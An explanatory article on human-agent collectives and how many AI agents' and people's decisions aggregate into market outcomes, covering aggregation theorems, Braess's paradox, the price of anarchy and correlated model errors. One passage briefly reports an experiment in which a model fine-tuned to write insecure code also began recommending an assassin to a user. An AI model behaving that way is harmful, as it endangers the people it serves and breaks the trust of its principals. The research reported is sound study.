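# Human-agent collectives: how the decisions of many AI agents and people combine into economy-wide outcomes

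## What is a human-agent collective?

A human-agent collective is a system in which people and software agents both make decisions and control shifts between them. An AI agent here means software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as searching, bargaining or paying, with little step-by-step instruction. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Examples of human-agent collectives include a stock exchange where trading programs deal alongside human traders, and an online shop that takes orders from both customers and their software. Every participant decides for itself or for its principal. Economists measure the aggregate outcome, which is a result for the whole group or economy, such as a price, total output, the share of income that goes to wages, or how often markets crash. This outcome can differ from what any participant intended.

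The name comes from *On Human-Agent Collectives* (2014), by Jennings, Moreau and colleagues. The paper describes systems that people and agents join and leave as the task requires. Participants have their own aims and resources, and nobody can order them to cooperate, so they need an incentive, whether money, reputation or interest in the cause. Either people or software can be in control. A parking system steers while the driver watches, and trading software places orders with people in a supporting role, but in many other settings the software only suggests and a person decides. These roles can also switch during a task, when an interrupted user leaves more to the agent or when an agent meets something unexpected and asks for help.

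### Four problems in one disaster

Jennings and colleagues use an imagined relief effort after a major natural disaster to explain their research agenda. First responders, aid organisations, reporters and local residents are at the scene. Some organisations fly drones. Residents have set up sensors, as people in Japan did after the Fukushima accident, when they built and deployed more than 500 Geiger counters within two weeks. People request help over social media.

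Each morning the participants register what they have and which tasks they would like to do. A person or a program drafts a plan, others accept it or change it (a different route, an extra task, more volunteers), and the software replans until the people involved agree. The team dissolves when the task ends. Forming such temporary teams is the problem of agile teaming, and the algorithms of 2014 were some way from solving it. They had coordinated tens of actors, assuming that everyone's wants and limits were known, while a relief effort can involve hundreds of actors who know little about each other. Another difficulty is that people tend to prefer stable teams.

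The division of control between people and software can change during an operation, which Jennings and colleagues call flexible autonomy. Responders may tell the drones to photograph a district and not to disturb anyone until they finish. But a human pilot has to take over if a drone must manoeuvre in a tight space beside a building, and a drone may need to interrupt the responders if its pictures show something important. As the operation grows, coordinators hand more of the planning to software, and they take it back when they notice that the software misjudges how tired the crews are. Jennings and colleagues leave open when people need to be in control and when software should override people's decisions.

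After some days the locals become less willing to help, and those who continue work only in their own neighbourhoods, so other areas have too few helpers. The collective result is poor even though nobody has broken a rule. Incentive engineering means designing rewards that lead people's individual choices to a better collective result. Examples are double pay for urgent work in other neighbourhoods, a reward for signing up friends and relatives, and a better reputation for residents whose reports of urgency agree with those of the professionals. A scheme that works in one setting may fail in another. In the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge, a contest to find balloons, the winning team paid people both for finding them and for recruiting others. Jennings and colleagues report that essentially the same scheme drew very few volunteers to the MyHeartMap Challenge, which appealed mostly to people's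 wish to save heart-attack patients.

The remaining problem is building an accountable information infrastructure, which would record how each map, sensor reading and decision was produced, by whom or what, and from which sources. People could use this record to judge how far to trust the data, since a home-made Geiger counter may deserve less trust than an aid agency's instrument. After a failed rescue, they could also use it to find out which human or automated decision went wrong. But the record will have gaps, because much human activity leaves only partial traces.

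In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, two of whom co-wrote the human-agent collectives framework, concede that it ignores the ethics and regulation of reducing people's autonomy or tracking what they do. They also concede that it does not explicitly cover how a collective copes when a person or a machine fails. They warn that even if engineers make each machine simple and intelligible, the connections among many machines and people, each with their own interests, will produce system behaviour that remains hard to measure, predict or control.

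### How a collective differs from a team

Most research on multi-agent systems has dealt with groups that contain only software or robots. Crowdsourcing platforms include people, but they usually fix who directs whom. A human-AI team differs from both because its members share an overarching goal, which Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe as the defining characteristic of collaboration. By contrast, a self-driving car has to coordinate with the drivers and pedestrians around it, but they are not a team because it does not share their destinations.

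Relief workers come close to being a team, while markets are more like traffic. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may both seek a deal, but one seeks a lower price and the other a higher one. Research on mixed groups of people and agents has concentrated on cooperation, as Gal and Grosz note, so researchers studying market-like cases have to borrow more from economics.

### What language models changed

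Older agents followed either hand-written rules or policies they had learned by trial and error for a particular kind of task. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a newer design in which a large language model serves as a general-purpose controller. The model draws on knowledge learned from internet text and can often handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. A principal can now assign such an agent a task by describing it in a sentence.

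*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 products of this kind as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to accept a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own, and be able to change its environment. The index grades autonomy by the user's role, from level 1, where the user directs and decides, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly work at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser work at levels 4 and 5, and two of the five in the index, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give the user no easy way to step in before they finish. On several business platforms, people configure the agent by hand, and then an incoming email or a changed database entry starts it without anyone's involvement. Jennings and colleagues imagined control passing back and forth during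 a task, but in some of these products the user hands it over once, at the start.

The accountable record is also still missing. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Six identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets sites check their origin. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so agents with different principals may well make the same mistakes.

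Agents now also use language to deal with one another, and *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) calls it the core medium of coordination in groups of language-model agents. But open dealings between agents with different owners are rarer than the talk of "multi-agent" AI suggests. Twenty of the 30 indexed products support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, while only six, all business platforms, support the Agent-to-Agent protocol. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* that many systems labeled "multi-agent" lack the autonomy and social interaction that the term meant in the older field. Often the models take turns, following a script written by a developer. An economy has no such script, and *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) traces many of the risks to agents acting together or at cross-purposes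 without mechanisms for trust or collective oversight.

Consumers still spend little through AI agents. The payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026).

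### From decisions to outcomes: the loop

AI researchers traditionally modelled a single agent as a cycle, which Gal and Grosz summarise: the agent acts, observes what changed, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. Everyone else counts as part of its environment. For an economy that will not do, since everyone else is running a cycle too. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, write down a version for many participants at once, with households, firms, banks and governments in one system. Slightly simplified, it has four lines:

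- oᵢ ~ Oᵢ( · | sₜ): participant i observes part of the current state.
- aᵢ ~ πᵢ( · | oᵢ): participant i chooses an action by a decision rule.
- a = G(a₁, …, aₙ): an aggregation rule collects the actions of all n participants.
- sₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | sₜ, a): markets and institutions turn state and actions into the next state.

The state sₜ is everything about the economy at time t that affects what happens next, such as prices, stocks of goods and bank balances. The sign ~ means "drawn from", so chance can enter at that step. The decision rule πᵢ may belong to a person, a program, or a person and a program together. G mainly collects the separate actions into one list, and the transition P describes how those actions change the economy. The cycle then repeats from sₜ₊₁. The notation assumes that the past matters only through the current state, so if a shop's record of yesterday's sales affects today's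 price, that record must be part of the state. Mi and colleagues fitted a loop of this kind to household and national data to forecast output and test policies.

In an invented example of one round, a seller has two pairs of headphones in stock at $50 each. Three people want a pair. Ana would pay up to $90, Ben up to $70 and Carla up to $60. Each has a shopping agent that is set to order if the price is within that person's limit. Ben and Carla let their agents pay without asking, but Ana wants to approve every payment herself.

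All three agents observe the price and the words "in stock". They do not observe that only two pairs remain or that the other agents exist. Their rules lead all three to decide to buy, but Ana's agent messages her for approval and waits. The list of actions therefore contains three orders, one of them late, and the seller's decision to leave the price unchanged. The shop fills orders first come, first served, so Ben and Carla get their headphones. Ana approves her order ten minutes later, when none are left. In the next state, the stock is zero, the seller has taken $100, and the shop's records show one unfilled order.

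Every agent did what its principal asked, but the result is still worse than it could have been. Welfare is the total value that participants get from an outcome, by some stated measure. Here the measure is what the headphones are worth to the people who end up with them, since the payments only move money from buyer to seller. Ben's pair is worth $70 to him and Carla's is worth $60 to her, for a total of $130. If Ana and Ben had bought the headphones, the total would have been $160. The $30 difference comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Carla gained $10 from her order, but it kept Ana from gaining $40, and Carla's agent followed a rule that didn't include Ana's loss. Ana came last because she kept control, so when autonomy is flexible, shoppers in such a market have a reason to give up control, even if all of them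 would rather keep it.

Suppose the same three shoppers return every day to find two new pairs, and the seller's software adds $10 to the price whenever an order goes unfilled. At $60 all three agents still order. At $70 Carla's agent drops out, leaving two orders for two pairs, so Ana's ten minutes no longer matter and the price stops rising. The market has reached an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing only their own decision. A lower price would bring the seller less, and a higher one would lose Ben's order, leaving one sale at no more than $90 instead of two for $140. No shopper would gain by changing whether they order. Total welfare has risen to $160, while the buyers' combined gain has fallen from $30 on the first day to $20, although none of them chose either result. Ana gets all of that $20, Ben gets nothing, and the seller takes the other $140.

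### Agents as economic actors

The shopping agents in the example did exactly what their principals wanted. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) doubt that we can assume agents will do so. Economists have mostly treated AI as a tool that firms use in production, and have studied its effects on jobs and growth. Hadfield and Koh instead consider software that makes transactions itself, on instructions as loose as a request to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

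Existing economic models seem well suited to such agents. Developers build AI systems to achieve objectives given the available actions and information, and textbook models describe people in the same way. In several experiments, language models made choices consistent with maximising expected utility (picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value). It might therefore seem enough to relabel the consumers in existing models as AI agents.

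Hadfield and Koh resist this. Other researchers dispute that language models have stable preferences at all. On one set of tests of strategic economic reasoning, the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing. That score is now old, and Hadfield and Koh caution that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Their point about groups should last longer. Even slight differences between human and AI behaviour can grow once everyone responds to everyone else, so an economic model that is nearly right about each agent could still be badly wrong about the market.

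Hadfield and Koh's remaining objection is that AI agents are optimisers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, then train it further towards answers that human raters score highly or that fit a set of written principles, and often add instructions that the user never sees. This process never produces a goal that someone could read off. Designers who do specify a reward explicitly cannot provide for every contingency, just as the parties to a contract cannot. In one experiment they cite, researchers fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes, and it also began to recommend an assassin to a user with marital troubles. In the notation of the loop, a principal knows her instruction and can see the action aᵢ afterwards, but she never sees the rule πᵢ that connects the two. Ana meant her $90 as a ceiling. An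 agent whose training had led it to treat the figure as a budget to spend would still have stayed within her instruction, and with enough such agents in the market, the seller's price would have settled at a different level.

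## Why can individual decisions not simply be added up?

In the headphone market, total demand at any price is the number of shoppers whose limit is at least that high. This count works because each shopper's limit is fixed. In a whole economy, what people will pay depends on their incomes, and their incomes depend on prices, because what one household pays is what another earns. Knowing what each person wants is therefore not enough to work out total demand, which can behave in ways that no individual's demand would.

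### When adding up works

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when total demand depends only on total income, no matter who has the money. Write Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) for what household i buys at prices p with income yᵢ. In the notation of Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, there must be a single demand function D such that, for every way of dividing income among n households,

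D(p, y₁ + … + yₙ) = D₁(p, y₁) + … + Dₙ(p, yₙ).

An Engel curve plots a household's purchases of a good against its income while prices stay fixed. Gorman's condition is that all households' Engel curves are straight lines with the same slope, so that Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)yᵢ. The slope b is the extra amount bought per extra dollar of income, and the intercept aᵢ can differ between households.

Two hypothetical households buy bread. The first buys 10 loaves a month plus 2 for every $100 of income, and the second buys 4 loaves plus 2 for every $100. With incomes of $1,000 and $500, they buy 30 and 14 loaves, or 44 in total. If $200 moves from the first household to the second, they buy 26 and 18, still 44 in total. But if the second household buys 4 loaves for every $100 instead of 2, the total is 54 before the transfer and 58 after it. A forecaster who knows only that the two households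 together earn $1,500 can then no longer predict how much bread they buy.

Few kinds of preferences produce parallel straight lines. Identical homothetic preferences do, because everyone has the same tastes and divides a budget among goods in the same proportions whether rich or poor. Quasi-linear preferences also do, because all extra income goes to a single good and demand for the rest stays the same. The headphone shoppers had quasi-linear preferences, since their limits did not depend on their wealth. Kirman (1992) notes in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that people may also divide their budgets in different proportions if each person's share of total income is fixed regardless of prices. He thinks few economists would find any of these assumptions plausible.

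### The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out which properties of total demand still hold without such assumptions. They studied an exchange economy, where nobody produces anything. Each consumer starts with an endowment of some of every good and trades at the going prices. A consumer's excess demand is what she wants minus what she owns, so it is positive for goods she buys and negative for goods she sells. Summing over a finite number of consumers gives the aggregate excess demand Z(p) at prices p, and the economy is in equilibrium when Z(p) is zero for every good.

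The consumers are as rational as a textbook can make them. They prefer more to less, and they prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one. Three properties then carry over from each consumer to the total:

- Continuity: a small change in prices causes only a small change in Z.
- Homogeneity of degree zero: Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive λ. Doubling every price also doubles the value of everyone's endowment, so nobody's choice changes.
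- Walras' law: p · Z(p) = 0. At any prices, the goods that people want to buy are worth as much as the goods they want to sell.

The theorem, in the form Debreu gave it in 1974, is that no other property carries over. As Kirman states it, for any function f with these three properties and any positive number ε, there is an economy of such consumers whose Z(p) equals f(p) at all prices greater than ε. Since only relative prices matter, the prices are first put on a common scale. The economy needs no more consumers than there are goods. *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (2026) uses the theorem to obtain three consumers whose combined excess demand cancels an unwanted term in its model of a three-good economy.

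The 2011 paper *Second-Order, Dissipative Tâtonnement* concludes that microeconomic foundations place almost no constraints on the form of the macroeconomy, a result it calls startling. Consumers' combined choices can even fail the most basic test of consistency. A textbook consumer who chooses bundle x when she could have had y will not later choose y when she could have had x, but a group of such consumers can.

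Making consumers more alike does not solve the problem. Mantel showed in 1976 that the result survives even if all consumers have homothetic preferences. Kirman reports that he and Karl-Josef Koch found a stronger result in 1986, which holds even when everyone has the same preferences and incomes are arbitrarily close to equal. Only exactly equal incomes, which make all consumers identical, rule out the badly behaved totals. So if every household handed its shopping to the same AI agent with the same goals, the theorem would still apply as long as some households were richer than others.

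One restriction returns when prices can approach zero. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (Castro and Gothen, 2025) shows that as one good's price falls towards zero, demand for that good grows without limit while demand for the others stays bounded. A function that behaves differently near zero prices cannot be the excess demand of an economy. Kirman knew an earlier version of this objection and thought his point still held. He seems right for most purposes, since economists mostly ask about prices well away from zero, where the theorem holds in full.

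### More than one equilibrium

An equilibrium exists under the standard assumptions. But *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) points out that economists who treat everything as happening in equilibrium also need it to be unique and stable, and that uniqueness and stability can both fail even in an exchange economy.

Suppose an economy has only two goods, bread and fuel, so there is one relative price, the price of a loaf in litres of fuel. Suppose people want more bread than there is at prices below 1, less between 1 and 2, more between 2 and 4, and less above 4. The market then has three equilibria, at 1, 2 and 4. Suppose also that the price rises whenever people want more bread than there is and falls whenever they want less, a process economists call tâtonnement (French for groping). From 1.9 the price falls to 1, and from 2.1 it rises to 4. At exactly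 2 it stays the same, but any small disturbance sends it towards 1 or 4. By the theorem, two perfectly rational consumers can produce this pattern. With three or more goods, prices may also cycle and never settle.

Economists usually predict the effect of a policy by comparing the equilibrium before the change with the one after it, but this method doesn't determine which equilibrium to use when there are several. Debreu provided a partial defence in 1970 by showing that equilibria are normally isolated from one another, so a small change should move the economy from its old equilibrium to the new one close by. Castro and Gothen strengthen this defence by showing that in any open set of the economies they consider, nearly all (an open and dense subset) have only finitely many equilibria, even when prices can come arbitrarily close to zero. Still, Kirman calls the argument from nearby equilibria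 full of pitfalls. A shock that lifts the bread price from 1 to 1.5 will fade, but one that lifts it to 2.1 leads to a new price of 4.

The theory also does not specify who changes prices, since, as Kirman notes, every participant takes them as given. In the headphone market, the seller's software changed them in steps of $10. If a market has several equilibria, a detail like the size of those steps could determine which one it reaches.

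### The representative individual

Many macroeconomic models avoid these difficulties by treating all consumers as one person, the representative individual. This became standard after Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which pushed economists to derive their models from individual decisions. A textbook individual's excess demand leads to a unique and stable equilibrium, so these models assume the uniqueness and stability that the theorem shows cannot be proved. Kirman argues that economists should abandon the representative individual.

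Nothing guarantees that a group of maximisers acts like a single maximiser. Even if a group does so today, a new policy usually affects some members more than others, so the individual who represented the group before the change may not represent it afterwards. In a model by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe, a regulator limits how far investors may borrow to buy shares, and the limit affects only some of them. One can still find a single investor whose choices match the new total, but it is a different investor, and studying the old one gives the wrong answer about how much share prices will swing.

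Even if the representative's choices still match the sum of people's choices after a policy change, the representative's preferences can differ from theirs. In 1984, Michael Jerison constructed an example with two people, each receiving a fixed share of total income, and a representative whose choices equal the sum of theirs in two situations. The representative prefers the first situation, but both people prefer the second. A government that judged policy by the representative's welfare would count a move from the second situation to the first as an improvement, even though it would make both people worse off.

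The assumption that one person earns and spends for the whole country also makes tests against data harder to interpret. According to the permanent income hypothesis, people set their spending by what they expect to earn over the long run. Changes in US labour income tend to last, so a single consumer with that income should adjust spending a good deal when it changes. Total spending reacts much less, which economists took as evidence against the hypothesis. Richard Clarida then built a model in which every person follows the hypothesis and saves for retirement, and people differ only in age. Total spending in his model is as smooth as in the data, so the earlier tests may have failed because they treated the country as a single consumer.

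A modeller could reply that few macroeconomic models need Gorman's condition, which has to hold for every possible division of income. They simply give one agent a utility function V(x; a), where x is consumption and a is some trait such as impatience or risk aversion, and hope that an agent with a suitable in-between trait can stand for a mixed population. Jackson and Yariv ask when this hope is justified. Let λᵢ be the weight of people with trait aᵢ, the weights summing to one. They look for a trait ā such that, for all possible consumption levels,

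V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ; ā) = λ₁V(x₁; a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ; aₙ).

They prove that this requires utility to have the form V(x; a) = c · x + h(a), where x is consumption and a is the trait. Utility must rise linearly with consumption, which rules out risk aversion, and the trait can only add a constant. Almost none of the utility functions in use have this form.

A simpler case, in which everyone receives the same reward, helps show why. Suppose two people have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that each is equally cautious about a given percentage of the reward whatever its size. One has a coefficient of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If their utilities are averaged with equal weights, Jackson and Yariv's formula gives the pair a coefficient of 0.5 for a reward of 1 unit and about 0.24 for a reward of 100. The pair's relative risk aversion therefore falls as the reward grows, even though each person's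 stays constant.

### What household data add

The theorem shows what total demand could look like, but not that it looks like that in real economies. Debreu's proof uses unusual consumers, each of whom always wants to buy more of one particular good, whatever the prices of the others. Several economists have replied that real populations differ in ways that make total demand better behaved.

Differences between people can make total demand smoother than any one person's demand. A headphone shopper buys one pair if the price is below her limit and none if it is above. With thousands of shoppers whose limits differ, total demand falls gradually as the price rises. If they all had the same limit, demand would drop to zero as soon as the price passed it. Antoine Cournot made this observation in the nineteenth century, and Jean-Michel Grandmont developed it much further in 1991. Kirman describes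 an example of Grandmont's in which preferences are so widely spread that a rise in one good's price increases total demand for every other good, which makes equilibrium unique and stable. The consumers in this example need not maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. This is mildly reassuring for an economy in which nobody can be sure what the AI agents are optimising, provided that the agents behave very differently from one another.

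Werner Hildenbrand proved in 1983 that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population than the one below, total demand obeys the law of demand (the demand curve for each good slopes downwards), and equilibrium is unique and stable. The demand of any single consumer need not obey this law. Kirman does not accept that real incomes are distributed in exactly this way, but Hildenbrand later argued for the law without this assumption.

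Hardle, Hildenbrand and Jerison (1991), in *Empirical evidence on the law of demand*, tested the idea on spending by British families. When the price of a good rises, a household tends to switch to other goods, which always reduces its purchases of that good. The household is also poorer, and this income effect can either raise or lower its purchases. Suppose a household buys q units and would buy r more if it had an extra dollar. A price rise of one dollar costs it about q dollars, so the income effect lowers its purchases by about q times r. People buy less of some goods as they get richer, so for those goods r is negative and the income effect raises purchases, which works against the law of demand. With many goods, these products form a matrix for each household. Total demand obeys the law if the average of these matrices is positive definite, which is roughly equivalent to the average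 q times r being above zero. Hardle and colleagues found that the British data met this condition, and they trace the result to richer households differing more from one another in what they buy than poorer ones do.

This is good evidence that real demand is more regular than the theorem requires. But a survey records each household at only one income, so treating differences between richer and poorer households as the effect of income requires an assumption about how households' characteristics are distributed. The surveyed households also chose their own purchases. If many households let a few AI models choose for them, and those models buy much the same things for everyone, the spread in purchases could shrink, and researchers would have to repeat the test.

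### A new road that slows everyone down

Even a unique and stable equilibrium may be bad for everyone in it. This cannot happen in the exchange economy, where every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Hadfield and Koh expect AI shoppers to bring real markets closer to this ideal because they can search and compare prices with little effort, although their mistakes about what people want work against this, especially when many agents err in the same direction. But the guarantee of efficiency depends on people affecting each other only through prices. Drivers affect each other through delay, and they usually don't pay for the delay they cause.

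The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the standard example in 1968. In the usual version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End. They can go through A or through B:

- Start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on that road, and A to End always takes 45 minutes.
- Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and B to End takes T/100 minutes.

The drivers split evenly, because if one route carried more cars it would be slower, and some of its drivers would switch. With 2,000 cars on each route, each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

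Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes almost no time. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End needs 20 minutes to reach A and 20.01 from B to End, about 40 minutes. Others follow. By the time 2,500 drivers use the link and 1,500 still go from Start straight to B, the new route takes 25 + 40 = 65 minutes, no better than before the link opened. But the other 1,500 drivers now need 45 + 40 = 85 minutes, because all 4,000 cars share the road from B to End. So they switch too, until everyone takes the link and needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

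No driver can improve on this alone. Someone who skips the link and continues from A to End needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Someone who goes directly from Start to B also needs 45 + 40 = 85 minutes. All 4,000 drivers would save 15 minutes if they agreed to ignore the link, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

The trouble is an externality, as it was when Carla's order cost Ana her headphones. A driver who leaves the link for the road from A to End loses 5 minutes. Her absence makes the road from B to End 0.01 minutes faster for each of the other 3,999 cars, which adds up to almost 40 minutes. She bears the whole cost and receives none of the benefit. (A toll on the link could change her calculation.)

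The drivers' 80-minute trips are the predictable result of each driver trying to save time. To see why, imagine the cars entering each road one at a time, and add up the travel time each car faces on entry. On Start–A, this is 0.01 minutes for the first car, 0.02 for the second, and so on. The sum over all roads is called the potential. When a driver changes route, the potential changes by exactly as much as her own travel time, so every switch that saves its driver time lowers the potential. The switching can stop only when no driver can save time by changing route. In Braess's example, the potential falls from 220,020 to 160,040 minutes after the link opens, but total travel time rises from 260,000 to 320,000 minutes because the potential leaves out the delay each driver adds for cars already on the road.

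### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members decide for themselves. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any arrangement could achieve. In the network with the link, drivers who choose for themselves each take 80 minutes. The best arrangement would send 500 drivers over the link and split the rest evenly between the old routes. The 500 would need 45 minutes and the others 67.5, an average of about 64.7, slightly less than the 65 minutes without the link. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

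Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total if the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic x, c(x) = ax + b, where a and b are not negative. This bound holds for any network, however large. The proof is short if we treat traffic as a continuous flow. Let f be the traffic on a road in equilibrium and g the traffic on it in the arrangement that minimizes total travel time.

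1. In equilibrium every driver is already on a quickest route. At the equilibrium delays, sending people along other routes cannot lower the total, so the sum of c(f)f over all roads is at most the sum of c(f)g.
2. On each road, c(f)g = c(g)g + a(f − g)g. The product (f − g)g is never larger than f²/4, so the last term is at most a quarter of c(f)f.
3. Adding up the roads, the equilibrium cost is at most the best cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost. Three quarters of the equilibrium cost is then at most the best cost, which gives 4/3.

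An older example by Arthur Pigou reaches the bound. A thousand drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 1 minute and a narrow one that takes x/1,000 minutes when x cars use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it, for a total travel time of 1,000 minutes. If half of them used the wide road, the total would be 500 + 250 = 750 minutes.

Real congestion often builds up slowly and then very fast, rather than in a straight line. If the narrow road took (x/1,000)⁴ minutes, all the drivers would still use it, and their travel times would total 1,000 minutes. The best arrangement would send about 331 of them to the wide road and reduce the total to 465 minutes. The ratio of the two totals is about 2.15, so the earlier figure of 4/3 depends heavily on the assumption that travel times rise linearly with traffic.

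Traffic has improved in some cities after a road closed. In Seoul, traffic around the Cheonggye Expressway sped up after the city removed it. In Stuttgart, new roads built in 1969 didn't relieve congestion until the city closed a section of them, and closing 42nd Street in New York for a day in 1990 reduced congestion nearby. These cases fit Braess's model but don't prove it, since the number of cars may also have changed. For example, when a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges carried more traffic, but fewer cars crossed the river overall. Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong avoided this problem in 2008 by calculating traffic flows on maps of Boston, New York and London. They identified specific streets whose closure would, according to their model, shorten travel times.

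### When an app picks the route

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze now suggest routes to many drivers, usually those with the shortest predicted time. Each app works for its user much as a shopping agent works for its principal. Suppose that in Braess's network only drivers with an app know about the link, and the app gives each of them the quickest route. The other drivers divide evenly between the two old routes. If n drivers use the app, the link route takes 40 + n/100 minutes and each old route takes 65 + n/200 minutes.

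| Drivers with the app | Their time (minutes) | Everyone else's time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

The first 500 users lower the average travel time. Each new user after that raises it, and past 2,500, even app users take longer than they did before the link opened. Yet in every row that has both kinds of driver, those with the app arrive at least 10 minutes before those without it, so everyone has a good reason to install it. A study that compared users with non-users would find large savings even when the app had made both groups worse off. Measuring the effect in a real city would require timing all the drivers before and after the app spread.

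The example is designed to show the harm and leaves out the benefits of apps, such as steering people around an accident. It also assumes that drivers without the app never discover the link. If they did, all 4,000 would end up using it anyway, and the app would only have made them switch sooner.

An app with enough users could in principle improve on the drivers' own choices by sending 500 of the 4,000 over the link and keeping the rest on the old roads, for an average of 64.7 minutes. But the other 3,500 would then spend 67.5 minutes on their route when there was a 45-minute one their app had not shown them, and a rival app that showed it to them would win them over. An agent that serves the whole group has to withhold something from its own principal, and in a competitive market few principals are likely to choose such an agent.

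## When do the errors of many agents cancel out?

In Braess's network, every driver judges the routes correctly, and the harm comes from delays that drivers cause others without being charged for them. AI agents can also do harm by misjudging what their principals want. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two harms from such mistakes. The principal ends up with different goods from those she would have chosen at the going prices. The mistaken orders also change prices, which harms everyone because prices then no longer reflect how much people want each good. Hadfield and Koh argue that prices stay undistorted if the market is so large that each buyer hardly affects the price, and if the agents' mistakes average zero and are independent of one another.

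Suppose a million agents order coffee for a million households, each of which wants enough for 100 cups a month. Some agents order too much and others too little. If these errors cancel out, total demand is right and so is the price, although many households still have the wrong amount of coffee. The errors don't cancel if one buyer is large. If a purchasing service orders for 200,000 of the households and gets the amount wrong by 10%, total demand is off by 2% even if every other order is correct. The errors also don't cancel if many small agents err in the same direction. Hadfield and Koh suggest that this could happen if agents favour certain marketplaces, or if a third party manipulates their choices.

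### How correlation limits the cancelling

Let eᵢ be the mistake of agent i, with mean zero and variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the mistakes of any two agents. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With n agents there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², so the average mistake ē has the variance

Var(ē) = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ²[(1 − r)/n + r].

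As the number of agents grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. If the standard deviation σ is 10 cups and the mistakes of a million agents are independent, their average is typically off by 0.01 cups. If r is 0.1 instead, their average is typically off by about 3.2 cups, the same as for ten independent agents.

| Correlation r | Typical error of the average, 100 agents | Typical error of the average, 1 million agents | Independent agents that would do as well as the million |
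|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 0.32 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 1.00 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 3.16 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.11 | 7.07 | about 2 |

Suppose the supply of coffee is fixed and a 1% price increase cuts purchases by 0.5%. An average mistake of 3.2 cups in 100 then moves the price by about 6%, while the independent mistakes would move it by 0.02%. Yet an auditor who compared agents two at a time would hardly notice a correlation of 0.1, because one agent's mistakes would account for only 1% of the variation in another's.

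Agents that run on the same model tend to make correlated errors. Suppose errors correlate at 0.3 between agents on the same model and at zero between agents on different models. If everyone uses one model, a million agents do about as well as three independent ones. With three equally popular models, two random agents share a model a third of the time, so the average correlation is 0.1 and the million agents do about as well as ten independent ones. But if errors also correlate at 0.2 between different models, the average correlation is 0.23 and the million do only about as well as four. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so how far their errors cancel out depends largely on how similar the errors of those three families are.

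### How alike are the models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues counted how often a pair's answers matched only on questions that both models got wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses among the wrong options. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

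When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. So were pairs of accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

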